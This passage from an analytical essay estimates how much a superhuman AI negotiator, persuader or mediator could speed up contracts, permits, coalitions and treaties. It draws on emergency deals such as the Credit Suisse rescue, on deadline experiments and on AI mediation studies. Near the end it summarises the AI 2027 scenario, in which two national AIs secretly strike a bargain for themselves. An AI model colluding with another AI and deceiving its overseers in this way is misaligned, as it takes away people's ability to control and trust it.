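After negotiators reach an agreement, they often still need the consent of a party, a parliament or a union's members. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. The narrower the range of terms acceptable at home, the harder it is to find a deal. But a narrow range also helps a negotiator, because she can truthfully say that her parliament would never accept less. If an AI made her parliament easy to persuade, the other negotiators would know and would offer her less.

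In Germany, the conservatives and the Social Democrats agreed on a coalition programme on 9 April 2025. The Social Democrats put it to a vote of their members and announced on 30 April that about 85% had voted yes. An AI that had talked to every member on the first evening might have raised that share, but the three weeks were mostly for members to read the programme and vote. On 6 May, the two parties had 328 seats in parliament, and their candidate for chancellor, Friedrich Merz, needed 316 votes. He got 310 in the secret ballot, and parliament elected him in a second vote that afternoon. No outsider knows which of the coalition's members of parliament withheld their votes, so even an excellent persuader would not have known whom to talk to.

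Treaties can take longer to sign and ratify than to negotiate. The EU and Canada negotiated their trade agreement from 2009 to 2014 and signed it in 2016. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, but in 2025 about ten national parliaments had still not ratified it. Moser and Rose count a negotiation as finished when governments announce a deal. They note that signing often comes weeks or months later, partly because lawyers still have to turn the political agreement into a contract. AI could speed up that legal work, and the translation of the text into the EU's 24 languages, without persuading anyone.

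A treaty can also take effect before every country has ratified it. The agreement to protect marine life on the high seas, which governments adopted in June 2023, needed 60 ratifications. It reached that number in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, after a fixed wait of 120 days. If it had required ratification by every country in the United Nations, it would probably never have taken effect. A persuader could speed up such a treaty by finding the 60 most willing parliaments and leaving the others for later.

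### AI as a mediator

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British volunteers wrote their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted a statement meant to express the group's shared views, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

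This was a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. Nobody in the groups stood to lose money or office by agreeing on a statement, either. The experiment mainly shows that AI can find wording that people recognise as fair to their views. Such wording helps where people disagree less than they think, or where a minority objects because nobody has written down its concern.

In a later project in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for its future and voted on one another's suggestions online. AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. Most of the ideas had very broad support. Residents cast a million votes in about a month, which would not have been possible in public meetings. But local officials still had to decide which ideas to pay for, and residents who all want better roads may disagree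 about whose road to fix first.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested AI agents with conflicting interests. Five agents negotiated a project with five open issues, such as its budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. In every game, at least seven of the 1,024 possible packages would have suited the other four. The same five agents played 20 different games of up to 15 rounds each.

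The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In games with two hard bargainers, Gemini reached agreement 47.0% of the time and Grok 41.5%. With one hard bargainer, Gemini reached agreement 36.5% of the time and Grok 45.5%. The researchers then had each agent score how far it trusted each of the others. The agents soon identified the saboteur, but the scores alone did not significantly raise agreement. When the researchers also explained how to use the scores, Grok's agreement rate with one hard bargainer rose to 68.5%, and its successful talks took about nine rounds instead of eleven.

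In most failures, the offer fell one vote short because the saboteur voted no and one hard bargainer rejected acceptable terms in the hope of better ones. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was but hardly ever noticed that its own vote had become decisive, which a mediator could easily have pointed out.

Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in about 95% of games without any help, so the low agreement rates are not typical of all AI agents. However, GPT-5.4-Mini sometimes accepted deals that were worse for it than no deal. Sarker and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models. Stronger ones might miss fewer deals, but they might also hold out more skilfully.

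### What a mediator can do that an advocate can't

An advocate tries to get one party a better deal. If all 27 governments hire superhuman advocates, each advocate can clear up misunderstandings by explaining its client's position clearly, but it also has reason to make its client look hard to satisfy. A mediator has no client in the dispute, so the parties can tell it things in confidence that they would not tell one another. It can then propose a package without revealing who would have accepted less.

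A mediator who can only make suggestions helps most when the parties misunderstand one another or have too many options to sort through, and much less when their interests conflict. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models committees whose members can neither pay one another nor compromise on substance, so each waits for the others to give up. Waiting tends to select the better proposal, but a committee can sometimes do better by choosing at random straight away, and it can improve on both methods by letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks. The outsider in the model knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. It helps because it has the authority to end the dispute, which the members have to grant beforehand.

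In Fearon's example, both states would do better to toss a coin today than to bargain for a year. In the equilibrium with a one-year delay, each state is willing either to hold out or to give in on the first day, so it must expect no more from holding out than from giving in. A coin toss would be better than giving in because it would give each state an even chance of the better deal. But a trade minister who lost the toss would have to tell her farmers that this was how she had lost their market. She might find it easier to say that she had accepted the recommendation of a very capable and impartial AI.

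The other governments would have to believe that the mediator was impartial. The companies that build the most capable systems are mostly American or Chinese, and a government might hesitate to tell a foreign company's software the least it would accept. A government could also lie, so the mediator would need evidence, as it does between two parties, but perhaps from all 27 governments.

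## Cases of very fast agreement and the effect of deadlines

People who think institutions could decide much faster often point to emergencies, when governments and companies have settled in days what normally takes months or years. Three such cases are well documented: the rescue of a Swiss bank in 2023, the peace talks that ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, and an American economic law from the first weeks of the COVID pandemic.

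### Credit Suisse in five days

In March 2023, customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, so fast that the bank was about to run out. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) reconstructs how officials arranged the bank's takeover by its larger rival, UBS.

| Date | What happened |
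|---|---|
| 15 March | The chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a major shareholder, rules out investing more. At noon, officials decide they need a solution before the markets open on Monday. At 4 pm, UBS gives them a page of conditions. |
| 16 March | The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, issues an emergency ordinance that takes effect at 7 pm. |
| 17 March | Officials tell Credit Suisse that it can choose between UBS and liquidation. |
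| 18 March | UBS agrees in principle, and the state agrees to cover some of its losses. Credit Suisse's chairman learns in the evening that the offer is 1 billion francs. |
| 19 March | Credit Suisse calls the terms unacceptable. Officials repeat the threat and get UBS to pay more, and the banks agree in the afternoon. By 5.47 pm, a small parliamentary delegation has approved 109 billion francs in guarantees. |

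Few people had to approve the merger. The constitution lets the Federal Council issue emergency ordinances, and the delegation can commit money on behalf of parliament. In April, the larger chamber voted against the guarantees, but the vote had no legal effect. The Competition Commission first heard of the merger on 17 March, could not examine it in time, and left the decision to FINMA, the financial regulator. Nobody took minutes of the crisis committee's meetings from 17 to 19 March. The law firm Lindemann Law notes that the shareholders had no vote. They received 0.76 francs per share for stock that had closed at 1.86.

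The five-day rescue also depended on months of preparation. Officials first discussed a merger with UBS on 21 October 2022. By mid-January, Credit Suisse had drawn up a shortlist of four buyers and filled a data room. The deal came 149 days after the October discussion, slightly longer than the 135 days of private talks in American takeovers with one bidder.

UBS paid 40 million francs for the loss cover and gave up the guarantees in August 2023, so they cost taxpayers nothing. Most of the later trouble came from FINMA's decision to wipe out about 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds, which the bank could cancel if it got into certain difficulties. About 3,000 bondholders appealed. The Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order because the bank still had enough capital, so the condition in the bonds had not been met, and because the part of the emergency ordinance that FINMA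 relied on was unconstitutional (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). FINMA (2025) announced an appeal. SRF reported in July 2026 that the appeal was still pending and that Japanese investors had started international arbitration (*US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*).

Other challenges failed. CDBF's *State responsibility (Act I)* describes how Switzerland's highest court rejected a claim by a couple who had bought shares days before the rescue. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the same court upheld the government's bonus cuts in September 2026. In a separate case, 39 shareholders are suing UBS over the price. Swissinfo reports that the Zurich Commercial Court has asked two experts to work out what the bank was worth, which nobody had time to do in March 2023.

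Shareholders who can vote on a rushed deal can reopen it sooner. In March 2008, JPMorgan agreed to buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share. finews.asia's *UBS-CS Not the First Forced Bank Merger to Land in Court* reports that shareholders sued a few days later and that JPMorgan raised the price to $10 the same day. The shareholders could also have voted the deal down, which probably worried JPMorgan at least as much as the lawsuit.

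### Dayton in three weeks

The war in Bosnia began in 1992 and killed about 100,000 people. In July 1994, five outside powers proposed giving 51% of the land to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49% to the Bosnian Serbs. The Bosnian Serbs, who then held about 70%, refused. In the summer of 1995, Croatian and Bosnian offensives reduced their share to roughly half, and NATO bombed their forces from 30 August into September. The parties agreed on basic principles on 8 September and on a ceasefire in October.

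The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia met on 1 November at an air base in Dayton, Ohio. On 21 November, when the American hosts were about to announce that the talks had failed, the presidents agreed on almost the same division of land as in the 1994 plan. They signed the agreement in Paris on 14 December.

Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, had obtained written authority to decide for the Bosnian Serbs, and kept their delegates away from the final map. He wanted an end to international sanctions, and the United Nations suspended them the day after the talks ended. The two sides left their last dispute, over the town of Brčko, to arbitrators, who were supposed to decide within a year but took until 1999.

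The presidents also brought a new constitution into force by signing it, without a referendum. It reserves the three seats in the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminates against others, such as Jews and Roma, but thirty years after Dayton the rule was still in place. NATO sent about 60,000 soldiers to enforce the agreement. The talks stopped a war, which was probably well worth these drawbacks, but the terms the presidents settled in three weeks have been very hard to change.

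### Two trillion dollars in eight days

Senate leaders introduced the CARES Act, the main American relief law of the pandemic, on 19 March 2020. Almost 3.3 million people claimed unemployment benefits in the week ending 21 March, several times the previous record. Democrats blocked the bill in procedural votes on 22 and 23 March. Party leaders and the Treasury secretary reached a deal in the early hours of 25 March, and the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0 that night. The House approved it on 27 March, and the president signed it the same day. Representative Thomas Massie tried to force a recorded vote in the House, but its leaders had brought enough members back to Washington to defeat him.

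Congress skipped the usual committee hearings and amendments. The law offered small firms loans that they would not have to repay if they kept paying their staff, and it let banks rely on what borrowers certified about themselves instead of checking it. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. Congress added more in April and loosened the terms in June. In 2023, the inspector general of the agency in charge estimated that $64 billion of the roughly $800 billion in loans was potentially fraudulent, though the agency disputed the estimate.

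### What made them fast

| Case | Final bargaining | Earlier work on the terms | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 5 days | About five months of official planning | 85 days until the takeover closed |
| Dayton | 21 days | A similar map 16 months earlier | 23 days until the signing |
| CARES Act | 8 days | Little, but it used an existing loan programme | 7 days until the first loans |

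Arguments alone had not been enough in the two cases with a long history. On 1 November 2022, the finance minister and the head of the central bank asked Credit Suisse's chairman to prepare for a sale. They kept meeting him informally, and FINMA complained that they made no binding demands on the bank at these meetings. FINMA made such demands itself on 29 December, and the data room was ready about two weeks later. In Bosnia, mediators spent more than three years proposing peace plans before the military balance changed.

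In Fearon's example, two states take a year on average to agree. To bring the average down to five days, each side would have to lose as much every day without a deal as the disputed difference is worth in a year. Credit Suisse was in roughly that position when its customers were leaving, but a county negotiating over a factory is not.

A high cost of waiting does little to speed agreement when one side lacks information, as the strike models showed. UBS had this problem because it couldn't examine Credit Suisse's riskiest assets in a weekend. The Swiss state solved it by promising to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes, among other things, that no outside money of this kind is available.

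Emergencies also use up attention. The heads of the finance ministry, the central bank and the regulator worked on one merger for five days, and the Federal Council met on four of those days. They could not have done that for twenty mergers at once, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast the same people could handle their ordinary business.

### Deadlines in the laboratory and outside it

In experiments by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, published in 1988 as "The Deadline Effect in Bargaining", pairs of people had about ten minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages on a computer, and got nothing if they didn't agree in time. Roughly two in five agreements came in the last thirty seconds, and about half of those in the last five seconds. This rush at the end appeared in every condition the researchers tested, but the share of pairs who ran out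 of time varied with the prizes and with what each player knew, and was often between a tenth and a quarter.

These people could have agreed in the first minute, so a deadline sets the latest time for a deal, and many pairs reach one only then. A shorter deadline speeds up the talks, but in later experiments more pairs failed to agree with tighter deadlines, especially when their first proposals were far apart.

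Lawsuits also tend to settle close to the deadline. In one sample that Gerald Williams described in 1983, 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. But labour negotiators often let the deadline pass, because missing it usually changes little. More than half of the negotiations that Cramton and Tracy studied continued after the old contract expired, and in most of these staff kept working under its terms.

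The US Congress has to pass its annual spending bills by 1 October, but it passed all of them on time in only four years between 1977 and 2025. Usually it extends the old budget for a few weeks or months, which avoids most of the consequences of being late. In October 2025 it missed the deadline without an extension, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. Even a deadline that is painful to miss may not produce a deal if each party expects the other to get the blame.

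An exact deadline can also encourage waiting. If the deal will still be available the day before the deadline, someone who expects the other side to weaken loses little by holding out until then. But they lose more by waiting if the offer could disappear sooner. With a 10% chance of that each day, holding out for a day loses them, on average, a tenth of what the deal is worth to them. In models of overoptimistic bargainers who can make offers very often, the last-minute rush disappears when nobody knows exactly when the deadline is.

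### Could a persuader create the urgency?

A defender of fast persuasion can answer that somebody has to make people see the harm in waiting, and that an AI could do this earlier and better than officials can. The Credit Suisse case gives this some support. If an AI had convinced the bank's chairman to sell in October 2022, he would have had five months to look for buyers, and the shareholders could have voted. The decision would have come earlier, though the sale would have taken longer than five days.

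The AI could also create the danger itself. In early October 2022, a journalist's tweet about the collapse of a large bank started speculation about Credit Suisse, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs. The bank was already weak, but the episode shows that a message can make an imaginary danger of waiting real. A negotiator who did this on purpose would destroy the value of what its client wanted to buy and, in many countries, would be committing a crime.

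Proposing a deadline is more honest, but it can make failure more likely. Suppose the company and the landowner in the factory example have a 10% chance of failing to agree if they take the full fourteen weeks, and failure means fifty weeks of work on another plot. They then need an average of 14 + 0.1 × 50 = 19 weeks. If a four-week deadline raises the chance of failure to 25%, they need an average of 4 + 0.25 × 50 = 16.5 weeks. The deadline shortens the talks by ten weeks but saves only two and a half weeks on average, and it would save nothing if the chance of failure were 30%.

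The landowner also has to believe in the deadline. The company could pay a deposit that she keeps if it hasn't signed by 1 May. An AI could probably persuade both sides to accept such a clause on the first day, when neither knows who will want more time. But if both want more time on 30 April, they can agree to change the date, unless they have given someone else the power to refuse the change.

Persuading one leader to waive the procedure takes a single conversation and is the route closest to what happened in Switzerland. But the Swiss government added the clause about the bonds to its emergency ordinance on the day of the deal, and two and a half years later a court found that it had no right to add it. A county leader who sold land without the required public notice would give every objector a ground for appeal, and without a real emergency, a judge would have even less reason to accept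 the shortcut.

### The rushed talks that failed

These three cases are famous partly because they ended in agreement. On the weekend of 13 and 14 September 2008, American officials tried to arrange the sale of the investment bank Lehman Brothers to Barclays, a British bank, before the markets opened on Monday. Barclays needed its shareholders to approve a guarantee of Lehman's debts, the British regulator would not waive the vote, and the American government would not provide the guarantee itself. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday morning. The danger was at least as great as in the Swiss case, and the negotiators did not need convincing of it. But the Swiss officials had emergency powers and public money, and no foreign party with a veto blocked them.

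Peace talks can also fail under pressure. In February 1999, Western governments brought Serbian and Kosovo Albanian delegations to the French castle of Rambouillet, set deadlines and threatened to bomb Serbia. The Serbian side didn't sign, and NATO began bombing in March.

Suppose 60% of rushed talks succeed in five days and the rest collapse into bankruptcies, wars or lawsuits that take 400 days to settle. The average time to a settlement is then 163 days, but someone who studies only the successes will conclude that institutions can decide in five days. Nobody has a complete list of rushed negotiations, so the real success rate is unknown.

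## Estimates of the speed-up for a contract, a permit and a coalition

Nobody has timed a whole decision, from first proposal to signature, with a superhuman negotiator involved. Any estimate of the total speed-up must therefore combine measured durations with guesses about how much of that time each part of the process took.

### A twelve-month decision

Strategic decisions in the Bradford study usually took about twelve months. Nobody knows how that time was divided, so this estimate uses an assumed split of 1.5 months for preparation, 3 for evidence, 3 for bargaining and 4.5 for calendar wait, with no overlap. The first total in the table is measured, and every other figure is an assumption or follows from one.

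| What the AI achieves | Preparation | Evidence | Bargaining | Calendar wait | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 months | 1 |
| Prepares and bargains instantly | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 months | 1.6 |
| Also gets the meetings called early | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 months | 3.4 |
| Also gets the evidence put off until after the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 months | 24 |

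The second row includes all of the AI's ordinary work. The last two rows depend on whether it can persuade people to change the procedure. A chair who called the meetings early without any AI would get the decision in eight months, 1.5 times as fast, which is nearly the speed-up a perfect negotiator would achieve without changing the calendar.

The speed-up in the second row depends a good deal on how the time is split between bargaining and the calendar wait. If bargaining took 6 months and the wait 1.5 months, instant preparation and bargaining would make the decision 2.7 times as fast. If bargaining took 1 month and the wait 6.5 months, the decision would be only 1.3 times as fast.

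The estimate in the last row is fragile. Two extra weeks would halve the speed-up from 24 times to 12 times. Decisions made without evidence also go wrong more often. Assuming one in five had to start again and took the full twelve months the second time, the average would be 2.9 months, about four times as fast as today.

### A supplier contract

Walmart's measured turnaround was 11 days, and its measured agreement rate was 64%. Assuming each failed negotiation needs 30 more days with a human buyer, the average over all suppliers is about 22 days.

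For a low estimate, suppose only the buyer gets a better AI. The supplier's staff still answer by hand, but the talks need three exchanges instead of five, so they take 6.6 days. If the agreement rate stays at 64%, the average falls to about 17 days, a 1.3-fold speed-up.

For a high estimate, suppose both sides use agents with limits that their owners set beforehand. At the speed measured in the simulated freight market, the bargaining takes a few minutes. If people then take a day to read the contract and 90% of suppliers agree, the average is 4 days, or 5.4 times as fast.

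If the owners also let the agents sign, a successful contract would take minutes instead of 11 days, which is thousands of times faster. The average would still be 3 days, because one supplier in ten would go to the human buyer, which would take a month.

Counting the twelve weeks of preparation from the earlier example, the first contract of a new kind takes 88 days instead of 106 even under the high estimate, a speed-up of 1.2 times.

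### A permit

American agencies took a measured median of 26.4 months (2.2 years) to complete the environmental impact statements they finished in 2024. The specialists who tested AI drafting thought it could save up to roughly 15% of drafting time. If drafting takes a third of the total, 8.8 months, and nothing else can run alongside it, saving the full 15% would cut the total to 25.1 months, a speed-up of 1.05. Instant drafting would cut it to 17.6 months, a speed-up of 1.5.

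The ceiling for a perfect applicant was 1.9 in the FDA's reviews of high-risk devices, so 1.5 is a plausible order of size here.

An AI negotiator could save more time by changing which review the project needs. Environmental assessments, the shorter kind, take the Department of Transportation 9.6 months on average (measured). If the AI redesigned a project so that it qualified for one, perhaps by moving a road away from a wetland, approval would come about 2.7 times as fast. It would have to suggest this before the agency started the longer statement. Assessments are faster partly because simpler projects get them, so a redesigned project might take longer than 9.6 months.

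### A coalition or a trade agreement

Moser and Rose found that trade negotiations took 28 months on average. Governments then need time to sign and ratify the agreement, assumed here to be 12 months. Forming a West European government took about 60 days on average in recent decades. Here, 21 of those days are assumed to go to a vote of party members, as with the German Social Democrats in 2025, although many parties don't hold one.

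The estimates in the table are based on the generous assumption that a superhuman mediator removes all bargaining time except the time caused by conflicting interests, which a mediator can do least about.

| Share of bargaining time due to conflicting interests (assumed) | Trade agreement, 40 months without AI | Government, 60 days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 months (2.1 times as fast) | 31 days (2.0) |
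| 50% | 26 months (1.5) | 41 days (1.5) |
| 75% | 33 months (1.2) | 50 days (1.2) |

No study shows which row applies in either case. The closest evidence is on internet standards, where conflict explained at most 179 of the 774 days (23%), and most of the rest went to drafting and review rather than bargaining.

### Longer queues and defensive slowing

The table lists the low and high speed-ups from each case and adds one plausible setback. All of these values are assumed. For the twelve-month decision, the high estimate is the 3.4 from early meetings. A figure below 1 means the decision takes longer than it did before anybody had AI.

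| Decision | Low | High | Setback | Low with setback | High with setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month decision | 1.6 | 3.4 | The other side adds two months of outside valuation and legal review | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Supplier contract | 1.3 | 5.4 | Someone spends one more day checking each contract | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Permit | 1.05 | 1.5 | The file spends four more months in queues | 0.9 | 1.2 |
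| Trade agreement | 1.2 | 2.1 | Conflicting interests hold up the talks twice as long | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The four months added to the permit come from the queue model, in which files take twice as long to get through an office that can clear ten a month when arrivals rise from 9 to 9.5. A file that used to spend four months of its review waiting in such offices would now spend eight. This setback is also the easiest to reverse. If AI helped the officers clear 15% more files and arrivals stayed at nine, the original four months of waiting would shrink to 1.6. With instant drafting as well, the permit would take 15.2 months, 1.7 times as fast as today.

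Fearon's model predicts the trade agreement's setback if each government's adviser persuades it to halve its discount rate. If conflict already accounts for half of the bargaining time, the extra time the governments spend holding out would exactly cancel the time the mediator saves.

### What growth forecasts assume about human decisions

Estimates of how fast an economy could grow once AI and robots do all the work depend partly on how long researchers expect people to take over permits and contracts. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast factories could build more factories if robots supplied the labour and all output went into growth. With plants running around the clock and no delays, the economy would double in about ten and a half months. If buildings came into use two years after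 builders paid for the materials, it would double in about 17 months. His delays cover transport, installation and construction, but not the wait for permission.

A two-year wait for a permit should do less harm than a two-year construction delay, because a company waiting for a permit hasn't yet bought the steel. The number of applications is a bigger problem. If the economy doubles every 17 months and factories stay the same size, applications will double every 17 months too. An office that receives nine a month and can process ten will fall behind in less than three months, and its queue will keep growing. To keep up, either one approval has to cover many factories, or software has to make some of the decisions.

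In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that regulation will slow the build-out but can hardly stop it, because the work will move to whichever state or country allows it. Each additional place therefore raises the odds of approval, whereas each additional government lowers them when all 27 must sign. If we assume that each of 50 places has an independent 5% chance of saying yes quickly, the chance that at least one does is 92%. A builder who can go anywhere therefore needs a superhuman persuader much less than a company that needs approval from one particular county. The argument is weaker for mines and power lines, which can't move so freely.

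Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible, since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But he also points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By that reckoning, a two-year wait for permits would matter enormously to a country with a rival. That may be why the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) includes his case that competition makes restraint unstable. The person who reposted the interview on a forum objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

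A government with fewer veto players might decide faster. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the point that authoritarian regimes may have a structural advantage in fast industrial growth. The computer firms Eisenhardt studied give a small reason for doubt, since those with powerful chief executives decided no faster than the others.

### Zones without red tape

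*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments stop requiring permits. The United States and China are in an arms race in 2028 and set up special economic zones where an AI plans the factories and the usual rules don't apply. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own. This corresponds to the last two rows of the twelve-month table, where the gain comes from changing the procedure.

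The AI Futures Project states that its scenario would work even if its AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many important people already believe that they can trust the AI, and they are also worried about voters, jobs and China. Outside the zones, new medicines still move "excruciatingly" slowly through the FDA. The two countries don't agree to end the arms build-up until 2029, although each has a superintelligent adviser. They agree by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed one that neither country can turn against the other. This would address the problem of promises that shift future power, except that in the story the two AIs have secretly made the bargain for themselves.

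In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, compares the scenario's build-out to Willow Run, the American bomber factory of the Second World War. Three years after the government asked Ford to build it, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. The scenario supposes that a superintelligence could do as well in one year, though Alexander is sceptical. This threefold speed-up is slightly below the 3.4 in the twelve-month table, but unlike that figure, it would have to come mostly from faster building and training. Willow Run already had almost unlimited money and government support, so a persuader would have had little consent left to win.

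Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give a better idea of the delays that remain once everyone wants the same thing. They assume that ordinary people stay in charge. In the most comparable past emergencies, the annual growth factor of production was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter-plane output, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. They estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries.

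These figures show how much a zone could help an American factory that needs a full environmental statement. Without AI, the review takes 26.4 months and construction takes 24, about 50 months in all.

| Change | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the statement instantly | 41.6 months | 1.2 |
| A zone removes the review | 24 months | 2.1 |
| A zone removes the review, and building takes 7.5 months, as in China | 7.5 months | 6.7 |

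The zone saves three times as much time as the drafting, but Congress or a state would have to create it first, and the table doesn't include the time that would take. One zone could serve hundreds of factories, so the added time per factory might be small.

### Critics who expect more friction

In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado argues that computers and the internet didn't end economic stagnation because they left in place the main bottlenecks in the biggest industries, such as land-use rules and obstacles to new energy projects. He cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he blames mostly on dysfunction in the industry. Unlike computers and the internet, a superhuman negotiator could try to change the rules themselves, but the record of permits suggests it would have to win many separate changes.

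People who would lose from automation can also bargain for delay. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automated cranes and lorries but won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after striking for nearly five months. The article suggests that a large enough group of lawmakers could stop a wave of automation. Cheap and tireless AI persuaders would help workers organise against automation, but would also help the companies they oppose.

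The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a wider dispute over how quickly companies will adopt AI. Some people expect adoption to be almost seamless, while others expect AI's errors, and the work of reorganising around it, to slow companies down. Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows AI's development, because AI now has to learn by doing. If he is right, an AI negotiator that learned from the results of its deals would have to wait a year to learn from each decision that takes twelve months.

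The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) mainly objects that the AI 2027 scenario is "unrealistically smooth". Surprises such as firm regulation can slow events down by more than lucky breaks can speed them up. The single most likely story therefore reaches its climax at the end of 2027, while the median falls around 2030 or 2031.

The same is true of approvals. Suppose a plan needs five in a row, and each has a 90% chance of taking two months and a 10% chance of taking fourteen. The most likely total is ten months, but the average is sixteen. An AI that halved the time of every smooth approval would save four and a half months on average. One that only prevented the rare long fights would save six.
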